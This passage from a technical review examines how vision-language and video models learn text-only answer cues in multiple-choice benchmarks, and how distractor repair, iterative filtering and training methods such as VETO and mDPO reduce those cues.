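1. **Test it with and without the input, using at least two kinds of blank.** If the blind score rises, the model has learned to answer some questions from the text, but it may still use the input when it has it. If the blind score stays near chance, the test found no text-only shortcut. A shortcut that combines the text and the input could remain.
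2. **Swap in inputs that make another option true.** If the choice follows the new input, the input affects the answer. If it stays with the old key, the text outweighs the input on those questions. If it moves to other wrong options, the model probably can't read the new input reliably.
3. **Use closely matched pairs.** If the model gets both answers right more often than blind guessing allows, it can detect some difference between the two inputs. How closely the inputs match determines whether that difference is likely to be the intended one.
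4. **Replace the distractors.** If the fine-tuned model loses more accuracy than a suitable comparison model, it probably relied on features of the original distractors. A similar loss in both suggests that the new distractors are harder.
5. **Ask for free answers where the question allows it.** An improvement after training means that the model has learned something it can use without the options, although that could be world knowledge. A lower score than on multiple choice is not evidence of a cue by itself.
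6. **Test it on outside data, again with and without the input.** If accuracy with the input rises and blind accuracy does not, the model has probably learned a skill that transfers. If only blind accuracy rises, it has become better at guessing from text. If neither rises, the training may have taught it nothing general, or the new data may be too different to show what it learned.

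## Can better-written or filtered questions remove the cue?

A builder can try to repair a set of questions by rewriting the distractors or by deleting the questions that reveal their answers. In the driving study, Kulgod and colleagues replaced Gemini's distractors with the correct answers to other questions, and the fine-tuned model's blind accuracy fell nearly to chance. These *borrowed keys* are easy to make, but they work less well when the questions differ from one another.

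### When do borrowed keys work?

Using correct answers from other questions as the wrong options removes any cue that is in the options alone. If the builder draws three of these answers at random, all four options come from the same pool, and a model that sees only the options cannot beat chance.

The question can still point to the answer. Let $p(o \mid q)$ be the probability that option $o$ is the key to question $q$, and let $p(o)$ be how common $o$ is among all the keys, which is also how often it turns up as a borrowed distractor. The best blind guess is the option with the highest ratio

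$$\frac{p(o \mid q)}{p(o)}$$

The ratio is one for every option only if the question gives no information about its answer. This is roughly true of the driving data, because "What does the white van do in this clip?" fits every manoeuvre and the manoeuvres are about equally common. But in a surgical dataset, a question such as "What is the surgeon using the clip applier for?" rules out most of the answers.

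*SUREON* tested borrowed keys on questions of this second kind. GPT-5 wrote the questions and keys from transcripts of narrated surgical videos, and the researchers used keys from other questions of the same type as distractors. Without the video, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 55.6% on four-option questions, where chance is 25%. Blind fine-tuning raised this to 69.9%. The high score before fine-tuning suggests that general medical knowledge is often enough to tell which answer fits.

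A simple model gives an idea of how many borrowed answers were out of place. Suppose each distractor fits the question with probability $f$, and the test-taker rules out those that do not fit and guesses among the rest. The expected accuracy with four options is

$$\frac{1-(1-f)^4}{4f}$$

This equals 69.9% when $f$ is about 0.235, so roughly three in four borrowed answers would be recognisable misfits. The same $f$ predicts 51% with seven options, but the trained model scored 62.3%. The misfits therefore probably cluster, with nearly all the borrowed answers being recognisable misfits in some questions and few in others.

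Borrowing wrong answers only from very similar questions would reduce the misfits, but some of the borrowed answers could also be correct. In the driving data, each clip has one label, so any other label is wrong by definition. But two statements about the same moment in an operation can both be true, and this is more likely when the questions are more alike.

Researchers knew that distractors mattered before language models wrote them. Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, studied multiple-choice questions about pictures. They found that with some distractors, a model could do well while ignoring the picture, the question or both. They then rebuilt the distractors for two popular datasets.

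### Writing distractors in the style of the key

The original distractors in the surgical dataset, also written by GPT-5, tended to be shorter and vaguer than the correct answers. The *SUREON* researchers had three other language models, MedGemma, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5, write new ones. For each question, they gave the model up to 100 correct answers to other questions, preferably from similar operations, as examples of style and told it to match their length, vocabulary and level of detail. They also tried the three models without the examples, and a version that mixed distractors from all three.

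They tested every version on Qwen3-VL-8B without the video, first off the shelf and then after blind fine-tuning on that version. These are some of the results with four options:

| Distractors | Off the shelf | After blind fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original, by GPT-5 | 57.7% | 81.8% |
| Borrowed keys | 55.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama, without style examples | 48.1% | 88.2% |
| Llama, with style examples | 40.8% | 90.4% |
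| Qwen, with style examples | 41.5% | 78.3% |
| Three writers mixed, with style examples | 40.1% | 78.9% |

Llama's style-matched distractors ranked second best of nine versions in the off-the-shelf test but worst after training. Anyone who had relied on the off-the-shelf test alone would have replaced the original distractors with ones that gave the answer away more reliably. A builder who plans to train on the questions therefore needs to compare repairs by blind fine-tuning.

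An off-the-shelf model can detect familiar giveaways, such as three vague options beside a precise one, and the style examples removed many of those. But a model in training can learn any recurring difference between the key and the distractors. One such difference may be authorship. GPT-5 wrote both the keys and the original distractors, so when another writer supplied the distractors, only the key was in GPT-5's phrasing. Authorship cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen's style-matched distractors revealed slightly less about the key than the originals did.

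After training, questions that mixed distractors from different writers were about as easy to guess as those with only Qwen's distractors. The mixed distractors closely matched the keys in length, so length was not the remaining cue. Mixing makes the distractors less like one another, but the key still comes from a different source.

The researchers nevertheless chose the mixture for the final dataset, with six distractors per question. It had the lowest average of the two scores. For training data, the score after fine-tuning matters more, and borrowed keys did better on that score by nine points with four options and by ten with seven. With seven options, the blind model trained on the mixture still scored 72.5%, compared with 14.3% by chance.

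### Filtering with models that have learned the cue

Better distractors had left most questions answerable without the video, so the next step in *SUREON* was to delete those questions. Ordinary blind filtering uses only off-the-shelf models, so the researchers added models that had trained on the questions:

1. They divided the training videos into four groups.
2. They trained two blind models on three of the groups, one with the new distractors and one with the original ones, and used both to answer the questions in the fourth group. They repeated this until every group had had its turn.
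3. They also used an untrained model, and asked each of the three models every question five times.
4. They deleted a question if any of the models was right at least three times out of five.

This removed 100,532 of the 161,667 eligible training questions, or 62.2%. Some of those questions were probably sound, because models can guess the right answer by chance. If each model guessed at random and then always repeated its first guess, a filter using three independent models would delete 37% of seven-option questions that contained no cue. If every reply were a new random guess, the filter would delete about 7%.

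The filter also left some cues in the questions. Without the video, a Qwen3 model trained on the filtered questions scored 36.5% on validation questions that had passed a similar filter. That is about half of the 72.5% before filtering, but more than twice chance.

For the test questions, the researchers added a step called *distractor hardening*. They trained a stronger blind model with ten passes over the filtered training questions. For each test question, they then drew random sets of six distractors from the 18 that the three writers had produced, and kept the first set on which the blind model failed. If the model succeeded on the first 32 sets, they dropped the question. This removed about a quarter of the questions, and the trained Qwen3 model's blind score fell from 36.5% to 21.4%.

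Selecting distractors because one model fails on them is bound to lower that model's score. The researchers therefore also tested Gemma 4, which had played no part in the filtering or hardening. It scored 23.2% before hardening and 22.9% after. They take this as evidence that the procedure did not merely exploit Qwen's weaknesses. The check is weak, because Gemma had not trained on these questions and so had not learned their cues. Fine-tuning Gemma blind on the filtered data and testing it again would show whether hardening removed the cues or only made the questions harder for Qwen.

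### Did the repairs make the model use the video?

To see how the repairs affected training, the *SUREON* researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the dataset at three stages and tested each model on the final, hardened benchmark:

| Training questions | Number | With video | Blind | Blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distractors | 176,600 | 22.4% | 13.7% | 8.7 points |
| Style-matched, three writers mixed | 176,600 | 39.5% | 22.7% | 16.8 points |
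| The same, after filtering | 76,000 | 48.2% | 19.1% | 29.1 points |

The blind gap more than tripled, but the experiment favours the last model in several ways. The benchmark was hardened against a blind version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on the same filtered questions, so it excludes many of the cues this model would have learned. On new questions from the same generator, the model's blind score could be higher and its gap smaller.

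The first model's poor result may also come partly from an unfamiliar number of options. The benchmark has seven options per question, but the comparison of distractors includes the original distractors only in four-option questions, so the first model may have trained on four. It scored about the same as the off-the-shelf model (23.1%), so training on 176,600 questions did not help it on this benchmark.

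The model that scored 48.2% had also trained on 5.5 million questions from public surgical datasets, which further complicates the comparison. A version trained only on the filtered questions scored 44.1% with the video and 22.1% without it, a gap of 22 points. If the first two models did not train on the public data, it is fairer to compare their gaps of 8.7 and 16.8 points with this one.

The benchmark has only 299 questions scored for accuracy, so each of the higher scores has a margin of error of nearly six points. The improvement from the original distractors to the new ones is much larger than that. The benefit of filtering is less certain, because 44.1% is not clearly higher than 39.5%. Still, accuracy with the video did not fall when the researchers discarded 57% of the training data, which suggests that the model had learned little about surgery from the discarded questions.

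Making distractors harder also increases the risk that one of them is true. Six surgeons reviewed 602 questions from the hardened set and rejected 262, or 44%. They gave reasons for 178 of the rejections, and the most common, at 22.5%, was that the question was ambiguous or had more than one correct answer. Selecting distractors that make a blind model fail may favour such questions, because a model that guesses well can easily choose a true distractor and be marked wrong. No surgeon reviewed the 76,000 training questions, although those had not been hardened.

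### Does a filter protect against other models?

Filtering against one model helps only if other models find the same questions easy. Ovcharov tested this on the 11,990 questions of the Ukrainian judges' exam, using a blind test that hides the question and shows only the four options. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 this test eight times per question, with the options in random order, and deleted the question if the model chose the correct answer at least five times. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold on 2.7% of questions.

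The clues were concentrated in some of the exam's questions. In eight attempts at each question, Haiku never chose the correct answer for 3,517 questions and always chose it for 1,419. Random guessing would have produced fewer than one question answered correctly all eight times. This made filtering look promising, and 8,128 questions (67.8%) remained after it.

On the surviving questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%. A sample of 200 deleted questions gives the other half of the comparison, and combining the two halves gives a rough score for the whole exam before filtering:

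| Model | Deleted questions | Surviving questions | Whole exam, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.9% | 51.5% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 32.0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.5% | 25.7% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0% | 23.7% | 36% |

The filter worked well for the weaker models, whose scores fell to about chance. It removed about two thirds of Sonnet 4.6's advantage over chance, but only a quarter of GPT-5.6's. So the questions Haiku could guess were also easy for other models, but the strongest models could guess many that Haiku could not. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Ovcharov tested later, scored 49.3% on the remaining questions, so the failure was not specific to OpenAI's models.

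The questions that survive a filter also depend on the model used to filter them. Haiku often chooses a distractor on the surviving questions, because the filter would have removed them if it hadn't. Other models that tend to choose the same options as Haiku make the same mistakes, and their low scores can make the set seem to have fewer cues than it does. GPT-5.6 chose the same option as Haiku on only 35% of the questions, compared with 42% to 53% for most of the other models.

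Ovcharov did not fine-tune any of these models on the exam. Shin and colleagues filtered their questions before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still raised blind accuracy by at least 20 points. A model can guess the answers to questions that passed a filter if it is more capable than the filter or has trained on the data, and anyone building a dataset has to allow for both. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will survive. That would catch more of the questions that strong models can guess today, but not necessarily the ones that a fine-tuned model could learn to guess.

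### When the replacement distractors overshoot

Ovcharov also replaced the distractors in 197 exam questions with correct answers to other questions from the same area of law, matched for length and answer type. With the question hidden, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. With the question visible, it fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

He calls the result useless, on the grounds that a score of 16.8% is as exploitable as one of 38.6%, because an adversary can invert it. With two options, inverting a bad guesser does produce an equally good one. With four, it does not. Someone who avoids Sonnet's choice and picks at random from the other three will be right in

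$$\frac{1-0.168}{3} = 27.7\%$$

of cases. That is less than three points above chance, compared with almost 14 points for Sonnet's original score.

However, a fine-tuned model might do much better than 27.7%. The low score means that the key still differed from the other options in some consistent way. When Ovcharov chose borrowed answers similar to the question, they resembled one another and the key was the odd one out. When he chose answers similar to the key, the pattern reversed. A model could learn either rule from examples, but he did not train one, so the experiment gives only a lower limit on how much these options reveal.

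He reports that he found no way to choose replacements that brought the score to chance. In theory, drawing them at random from the keys in the same area of law would work, because nothing would distinguish the key from the other options while the question was hidden. The problem would return once the question was visible, because most of the borrowed answers would obviously belong to other questions. Choosing closer matches makes this less obvious, but the options are then related to one another in a way that can reveal the key. The driving data doesn't have this problem because every manoeuvre fits every question.

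Asking a model to write the distractors did not solve the problem either. On 113 questions, Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.1% with distractors it had written and 27.4% with the human-written originals. The sample is too small to establish that the model recognised its own writing. Ovcharov still advises against generating distractors with a model from a family that the test will evaluate, which is an easy precaution to take.

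Blind scores stayed at chance on the Swiss law exam, whose options only refer to numbered statements in the question. This format worked because the blind test hid the statements too. In a test about videos, a blind model would still see the statements and could use any cues in them.

### Checking again after every deletion

Deleting the most predictable questions in a single pass can replace one cue with another. Suppose 100 questions ask how many chairs are in a room, and the answer is 2 in 50 of them, 3 in 30 and 4 in 20. A model that always answers 2 scores 50%. If the builder ranks the questions once and deletes the 40 most predictable, all 40 will have the answer 2. That leaves 10 questions with the answer 2, 30 with 3 and 20 with 4, so a model that always answers 3 now scores 50%.

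If the builder recalculates after each deletion, the first 20 deletions leave 30 questions with the answer 2, the same number as with the answer 3. The next 20 come equally from both, which leaves 20 questions for each answer, so no constant answer scores more than 33%. Both methods delete 40 questions, but only recalculating reduces what a blind model can score.

Brown and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called *Iterative Bias Pruning*. It runs their stress test, deletes a small batch of the questions with the highest bias scores, and repeats both steps on the rest until no score exceeds a chosen threshold or the builder has deleted as many questions as they are willing to lose.

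They used the random forest version of the stress test to produce VSI-Bench-Debiased. In the earlier version of their study, they started with 3,056 questions about videos of rooms and deleted 937, or 30.7%. They then tested LLaVA-Video-7B on both sets, before and after fine-tuning it on 10,000 similar questions:

| Test | Model | With video | Blind | Blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off the shelf | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 points |
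| Original | Fine-tuned | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 points |
| Debiased | Off the shelf | 31.3% | 20.3% | 11.0 points |
| Debiased | Fine-tuned | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.6 points |

This is better evidence than the surgical benchmark, because a random forest was used to select the deletions and a different model, a video model, was tested. The fine-tuned model's blind score fell by almost 13 points, so the forest had found patterns that the video model also used. But fine-tuning still raised the blind score by 11.7 points on the debiased questions, compared with 18.8 on the original ones, so pruning removed a little over a third of the gain.

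Brown and colleagues emphasise that the fine-tuned model's blind gap is 34% wider on the debiased set. Most of the increase comes from the lower blind score, which leaves more room for a gap. As a share of the largest possible gap, it is 22% on the original set and 24% on the debiased one. The model gets less credit on the pruned test for answers it could have guessed, but it is only slightly better at using the video on the remaining questions.

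### A cleaned version of TruthfulQA

The two-option version of TruthfulQA pairs a true answer with a false one for each of 790 questions, and the true answers contain more negations. Namjoo and colleagues pruned it with a procedure called *Audit-Prune*, which starts from their classifier based on six surface features. For each pair $i$, they calculate

$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f| \, |\Delta z_{i,f}| \, \mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f} \, \overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

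Here $\beta_f$ is the weight that the classifier gives to feature $f$, $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the difference between the true and the false answer on that feature, in standard deviations, and $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average difference over all the remaining pairs. The last factor is 1 if the pair's difference has the same sign as the average and 0 otherwise. A pair whose true answer has an extra "no" therefore gets a high score, while a pair whose false answer has the extra "no" scores 0 for that feature and helps to balance the set.

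The procedure deletes the highest-scoring pair and refits the classifier, repeating until the classifier performs close to chance. It then checks the deleted pairs and restores any that do not push performance back above the limit.

Namjoo and colleagues measured that performance by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing, and set an upper limit of 0.53. They kept 476 pairs, and the AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528. When they instead ranked the pairs once and deleted them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

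Namjoo and colleagues also compared Audit-Prune with AFLite, an older filter that deletes examples that a group of simple classifiers can predict from a language model's numerical representation of the text. With the same number of pairs left, AFLite's AUC was 0.603. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because both methods are scored on the six features that Audit-Prune was designed to balance. A language model trained on the answers could use cues that those features do not describe, and Namjoo and colleagues warn that a low AUC does not prove the set is free of cues.

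A test on new data shows that the pruning changed what models learned. The researchers trained simple classifiers on top of nine existing language models, using either the full TruthfulQA or the cleaned version. They tested the classifiers on 131 new questions in which the false answer, rather than the true one, had the negation, hedging and extra length. Five of the nine classifiers did significantly better after training on the cleaned version. The one based on Llama 3.2 rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. Training on random subsets of the same size gave an average of 24.2%, so the smaller number of examples does not explain the improvement.

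With two options, 45.0% is still below chance, so that classifier still relied on some of the misleading features. None of the nine classifiers changed significantly on another 131 questions written without regard to those features. Pruning had made the misleading features affect several of the classifiers less, but it had no clear effect on ordinary questions.

### What pruning costs

Every deleted question makes the scores less precise. Reducing TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 widens the margin of error by about 29%, and the deletions from VSI-Bench widen it by about 20%. A smaller set can also rank models differently. Across 14 models, rankings on the cleaned TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.915 with rankings on the full set. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and only 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set. Some of the change in ranking could be an improvement,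 if the full set had favoured models that use surface features.

Pruning also changes what a dataset covers, because cues are more common in some kinds of question than in others. All 37 categories of TruthfulQA kept at least one pair, but the surgical training data lost more of some kinds of question than others. The filter kept 51% of the questions about the surgeon's actions but only 22% of those about the visible qualities of tissues and objects, which shrank from 15% of the training questions to 8%. A model trained on the filtered set gets less practice at the kinds of question whose text most often gave away the answer, although the skill they were meant to teach may be just as important.

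Brown and colleagues removed many questions about dishwashers and beds, whose sizes are predictable because they vary little from one home to the next. This makes VSI-Bench a better test of whether a model can measure what it sees. But the objects in the debiased set vary more in size than those in an ordinary home, so a score on it is a poorer estimate of how often the model would be right about the size of everyday furniture.

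## Can training be changed so that the model does not learn the cue?

Researchers have tried to keep models from learning cues by changing the format of the training examples, the loss, or the weight updates. Restricting the weight updates has worked best so far. Shin and colleagues used this method to reduce a fine-tuned video model's accuracy without the video from 49.8% to 25.3%, about chance, while its accuracy with the video stayed at about 89%.

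### Dropping the options early in training

A model cannot learn option cues from questions that have no options. Kulgod and colleagues therefore removed the options from many of the early training examples, so that the model had to describe the manoeuvre in its own words. The options gradually returned as training went on. The formula for the share of examples without options at training step $t$ is

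$$x(t) = \max\left(d_{\min},\; d_{\max} - d_{\min}\,(t/\tau)^2\right)$$

Here $d_{\max}$ is the share at the start, $d_{\min}$ is the share at the end, and $\tau$ is the number of steps over which the options should return. The formula as printed takes much longer. With a maximum of 0.9 and a minimum of 0.1, the share reaches its minimum only after $2.8\tau$ steps. With the researchers' settings (a maximum of 100%, a minimum of 0 and 670 steps), the share never falls, so the model would never see the options.

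They probably meant to multiply the squared term by $d_{\max} - d_{\min}$. The share would then fall to 75% by step 335 and to zero by step 670, after about three passes through the data. Training could run for up to 2,500 steps.

They tested the method on the rebuilt driving questions:

| Parts of the model trained | Options in training | With video | Blind, "not visible" absent |
|---|---|---|---|
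| Language part | Always shown | 75.7% | 27.9% |
| Language part | Dropped early | 77.3% | 30.4% |
| Whole model | Always shown | 88.1% | 29.5% |
| Whole model | Dropped early | 92.1% | 29.9% |

When the researchers trained the whole model, dropping options raised accuracy with the video by four points, which is about four standard errors. When they trained only the language part, the gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance. Blind accuracy did not fall in either case, so the method made the model better at the task without removing a cue.

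Option dropping had hardly any cue left to remove, because the researchers had already replaced Gemini's distractors. They did not try it on the original questions, where it might have helped. A model that can already read the clips when the options return has less to gain from a cue. But most of the training would still come after that point, and the cue in those questions identified the correct answer almost perfectly, so the model might still learn it.

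The teams behind the language models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 discarded multiple-choice questions or converted them to open-ended ones, according to *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Conversion works only for questions that make sense without their options, and rewriting a question can change its meaning.

### Training alongside a model that knows the cue

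Another approach is to give the model less credit for answers that the text already reveals. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a companion model that can use only the known bias. They then train the main model together with the companion and use the main model alone at test time. For option cues, the companion can be a model fine-tuned without the video.

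If the main model gives option $j$ a probability $p_j$ and the companion gives it $b_j$, the combined probability is

$$\hat p_j = \frac{p_j\, b_j^{\,g}}{\sum_i p_i\, b_i^{\,g}}$$

The number $g$ controls how strongly the companion affects the combined probabilities. Suppose $g$ is 1, the companion gives the key a probability of 92%, and the main model still gives all four options 25%. The combined probability of the key is 92%, so the push on the main model's score for the key is 0.08, compared with 0.75 in ordinary training. If the companion instead gives a distractor the highest probability and the key less than 3%, the push is about 0.97. The main model therefore learns mostly from questions on which the cue fails.

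A fixed $g$ causes problems when the main model can detect that the companion will be wrong. In an artificial test with three possible labels, Clark and colleagues added a token that usually matched the label but was random in some recognisable examples. In those examples, the main model gave the label suggested by the token an average probability of 22.5%, although that label was correct a third of the time, because the model had learned to cancel out the companion's mistakes.

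*Learned-Mixin* instead calculates $g$ separately for each example, which raised the figure to 34.5% in the same test. However, the main model can set $g$ to zero and learn the cue itself. *Learned-Mixin +H* discourages this by adding a penalty when the companion's weighted probabilities are too even, as they are when $g$ is zero.

Clark and colleagues reported a 12-point gain on VQA-CP, the visual question answering dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing. They chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, so the penalised version's results may be too optimistic. Knowing how the test set differs helps a lot on VQA-CP, because a model can score higher just by avoiding answers that were common in training.

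### Rewarding answers that depend on the image

Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a three-billion-parameter image model on 10,000 such pairs. Removing all images from the training data made little difference to the model's score on a test for made-up details in its answers, which suggests that it had learned mostly from the text.

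Their remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image changes. The model sees the same question $q$ and good answer $y$ with the full image $m$ and with a small crop of it, $m'$. The added loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{P_{\text{now}}(y \mid m, q)}{P_{\text{start}}(y \mid m, q)} - \beta \log\frac{P_{\text{now}}(y \mid m', q)}{P_{\text{start}}(y \mid m', q)}\right)$$

$P_{\text{start}}$ and $P_{\text{now}}$ are the model's probabilities before and during this training, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the full image raises the answer's probability more than the crop does. A separate term discourages the model from making the good answer less likely overall. On the same test, the model scored 2.96 out of six with mDPO, compared with 2.28 with ordinary preference training.

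Chen and Li propose a more direct penalty. Their quantity $B$ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the correct answer without the image, and they add $\alpha |B|$ to the loss, where $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. This keeps the probability close to its starting value, but a small change can still alter which answer the model chooses. If training raises the correct answer from 25% to 27% and lowers the three distractors equally, $B$ is only 0.08, but the model now chooses the correct answer without the image.

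Shin and colleagues compared Learned-Mixin +H and mDPO with ordinary fine-tuning on their clips of people handling objects. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.1% with the video and 19.3% without it.

| Training method | With video | Blind | Rise in blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6% | 49.8% | 30.5 points |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 83.4% | 32.6% | 13.3 points |
| mDPO | 87.0% | 45.3% | 26.1 points |

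Learned-Mixin +H removed much of the shortcut but lowered accuracy by six points. Accuracy may have dropped because the method gives less weight to questions the companion can answer, even though the main model could also learn from their videos. The method also used five times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, mostly to train the companion.

In the video version of mDPO, the researchers blacked out at least four fifths of the frames instead of cropping an image. The model may have learned to be less confident when most frames were black, but not to ignore the cue. That would explain why its blind accuracy, measured with no video, stayed high. The researchers ran each of these methods only once, with settings published for other tasks, so better tuning might improve them.

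### Keeping the updates away from the text

Shin and colleagues' own method, VETO, restricts which parts of a layer's input the fine-tuning can respond to. It works with LoRA, which keeps a layer's original weights $W$ fixed and trains a small correction $\Delta W = BA$. The matrix $A$ extracts a few features from the layer's input, and $B$ determines how they change the output.

1. **Collect text-only activations.** The researchers set aside 400 training questions and ran the original model on them without the videos or the correct answers. They recorded the numbers entering each layer that they planned to adapt.
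2. **Find the main directions.** They put these activations in the columns of a matrix $H$ and calculated $C = HH^\top/n$, where $n$ is the number of columns. The eigenvectors of $C$ are directions in the layer's input, and their eigenvalues show how much of the activations' squared size lies along each one.
3. **Choose how many to block.** They kept the fewest directions that together accounted for at least 95% of the total. This took an average of about 250 directions out of 3,584.
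4. **Project every update.** With the chosen directions as the columns of $U$, they replaced $A$ after each training step with

$$A \leftarrow A(I - UU^\top)$$

The identity matrix $I$ leaves an input unchanged, and subtracting $UU^\top$ removes the part that lies along the blocked directions. For any input $u$ made up only of those directions, the correction is then zero:

$$(W + \Delta W)u = Wu$$

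Suppose a layer receives two numbers, and text alone affects only the first. One row of $A$ is (0.3, 0.4). If text alone produces the input (5, 0), this row gives 1.5, so the correction can change the model's answer. Blocking the first direction changes the row to (0, 0.4), and the same input now gives zero. If adding a video changes the input to (5, 2), the new row gives 0.8, so the model can still learn from the video's effect.

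In the real model, the blocked directions contained 95% of the text-only activations by squared size, but only 88% of the activations at the same text positions when the video was present. This difference allows the model to learn from the video. The method blocks nearly all new responses to text alone, so nobody has to identify the cue.

### Was the cue needed for the high score?

With VETO, accuracy with the video was 89.2%, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The model gained almost no ability to answer without the video, and its blind accuracy was 25.3% instead of 49.8%. It therefore did not need the cue to score high.

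The blind score rose by 6.0 points from 19.3%, which is below chance. A model that merely lost its old preferences and guessed at random would show about the same rise.

Several variations show which parts of the method matter:

| Restriction on the updates | With video | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Same number of random directions | 89.6% | 49.6% |
| Text directions, blocked only at the start | 88.7% | 49.2% |
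| Text directions, removed once after training | 82.4% | 21.6% |
| Text directions, blocked after every step | 89.2% | 25.3% |
| The same, but covering 90% of text activations | 88.6% | 32.1% |
| The same, but covering 99% of text activations | 89.5% | 20.4% |

Blocking random directions had no effect, so the benefit did not come just from limiting how the model could change. Blocking the text directions only at the start also failed, because later updates moved back into them. Removing those directions after training suppressed the shortcut but also removed part of what the model had learned about the videos, whereas a model blocked throughout training could learn the task another way.

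Shin and colleagues checked for a cue that the model uses only when a video is present. They supplied the video but stopped the text part of the model from attending to it. Accuracy was 49.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 30.2% with VETO. The VETO model may therefore still have used a weak cue when a video was present, but most of the shortcut was gone.

The result also held across all seven video models. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, VETO raised accuracy with the video by nearly the same amount and raised blind accuracy much less. It added only about 6% to the training time.

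### Results on six other benchmarks

Shin and colleagues also tested the VETO version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same six outside benchmarks as the ordinary fine-tuned one:

| Benchmark | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | VETO | Blind rise, ordinary | Blind rise, VETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Test | 61.1% | 61.1% | 64.3% | 17.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Vinoground | 55.9% | 63.5% | 66.9% | 13.5 points | 7.7 points |
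| AoTBench | 41.3% | 53.1% | 55.2% | 10.9 points | 5.6 points |
| MVBench | 58.0% | 56.5% | 58.0% | 7.8 points | 3.5 points |
| TVBench | 42.4% | 44.3% | 46.4% | 7.6 points | 3.0 points |
| TempCompass | 64.0% | 65.8% | 67.6% | 4.0 points | 2.4 points |

VETO scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on all six, by a little over two points on average. This is better evidence of a benefit than the original test, where the training cue still worked, so removing it could not be expected to raise the score.

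Some of the gain may not have come from suppressing the cue. On Perception Test, the model with random directions blocked scored 62.1%, one point more than after ordinary fine-tuning. That difference is within the variation between runs, but VETO scored only about two points higher than this random control.

### What else might VETO block?

VETO limits new uses of text, whether they rely on cues or on sound knowledge. In a surgical dataset, for example, it might hinder the model from learning what an unfamiliar instrument is for. VETO therefore suits tasks in which the model already understands the language and mainly needs to learn from the video. It does not remove cues that the model already used before fine-tuning.

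Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, Something-Something v2. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NExT-QA and STAR, two video datasets with more varied questions. With VETO, accuracy without the video rose by 1.3 points on each dataset, compared with 8.1 points on NExT-QA and 11.6 on STAR with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy with the video was about the same under both methods, but neither method improved it by more than three points over the original model, so these datasets were a weaker test of whether VETO preserves learning.

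All of these experiments used multiple-choice questions, and it is unclear how well VETO would work for free-form answers, for which the researchers had no direct measure of the shortcut. Nobody has yet tested VETO on distractors like Gemini's in the driving study, where the cue pointed to the correct answer about 92% of the time.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

Reinforcement learning often follows supervised fine-tuning. In a common version, the model writes several answers to each question, a program grades them, and training makes the better answers more likely. A correct letter earns the same reward whether the model used the video or a cue. If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. With a cue that makes each answer right 95% of the time, eight independent answers would all be right for about two thirds of questions,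 so training would do little to teach the model to use the video.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested this with a text shortcut they could add or remove. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on pictures of labelled points and asked it questions such as which coordinate the lowest point had. One version of the training prompts also included a caption that the model could use to work out the answer.

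Both versions earned almost full marks in training. When the researchers then tested them with the picture but no caption, the model trained without captions had gained 32.3 points, while the model trained with captions had gained only 12.0. The text shortcut had prevented most of the visual learning, as a strong option cue can in fine-tuning. But the caption contained real information about the picture, so the experiment does not show how readily reinforcement learning finds a subtle pattern in distractors.

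Ye and colleagues also trained models on ordinary geometry problems with every picture replaced by a grey rectangle. When tested with the real pictures, the three-billion-parameter model still achieved about half of the usual gain, and the seven-billion-parameter model achieved nearly four fifths. The smaller model's accuracy without the pictures rose by less than five points under every training condition, so training without pictures had taught it something that helped mainly when the pictures were provided.

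Blind accuracy can also rise simply because a model learns to answer in the expected format. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four models on questions about simulated collisions. Blind accuracy rose by 5.7 to 20.0 points on 105 test questions, but it started well below the 25% chance level and ended between 23.8% and 31.4%. Always choosing C would also have scored 31.4%. One model started at 4.8%, which is too low for random guessing, so it probably often failed to give a letter in the expected format.

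Qwen2.5-VL-7B's blind accuracy on MVBench rose from 15% to between 40% and 43%, whether the model had trained on the collision questions, on puzzles made from unlabelled videos, or on both. A cue specific to the collision questions is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, but better formatting or a general guessing strategy could.

Sadhu and Cooper also compared the two training methods on the same pool of questions. With the video, the model's score rose from 60.7% to 71.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 67.4% after reinforcement learning. These scores measure how well the model learned the task, so the lower score does not mean that the model learned fewer cues under reinforcement learning.

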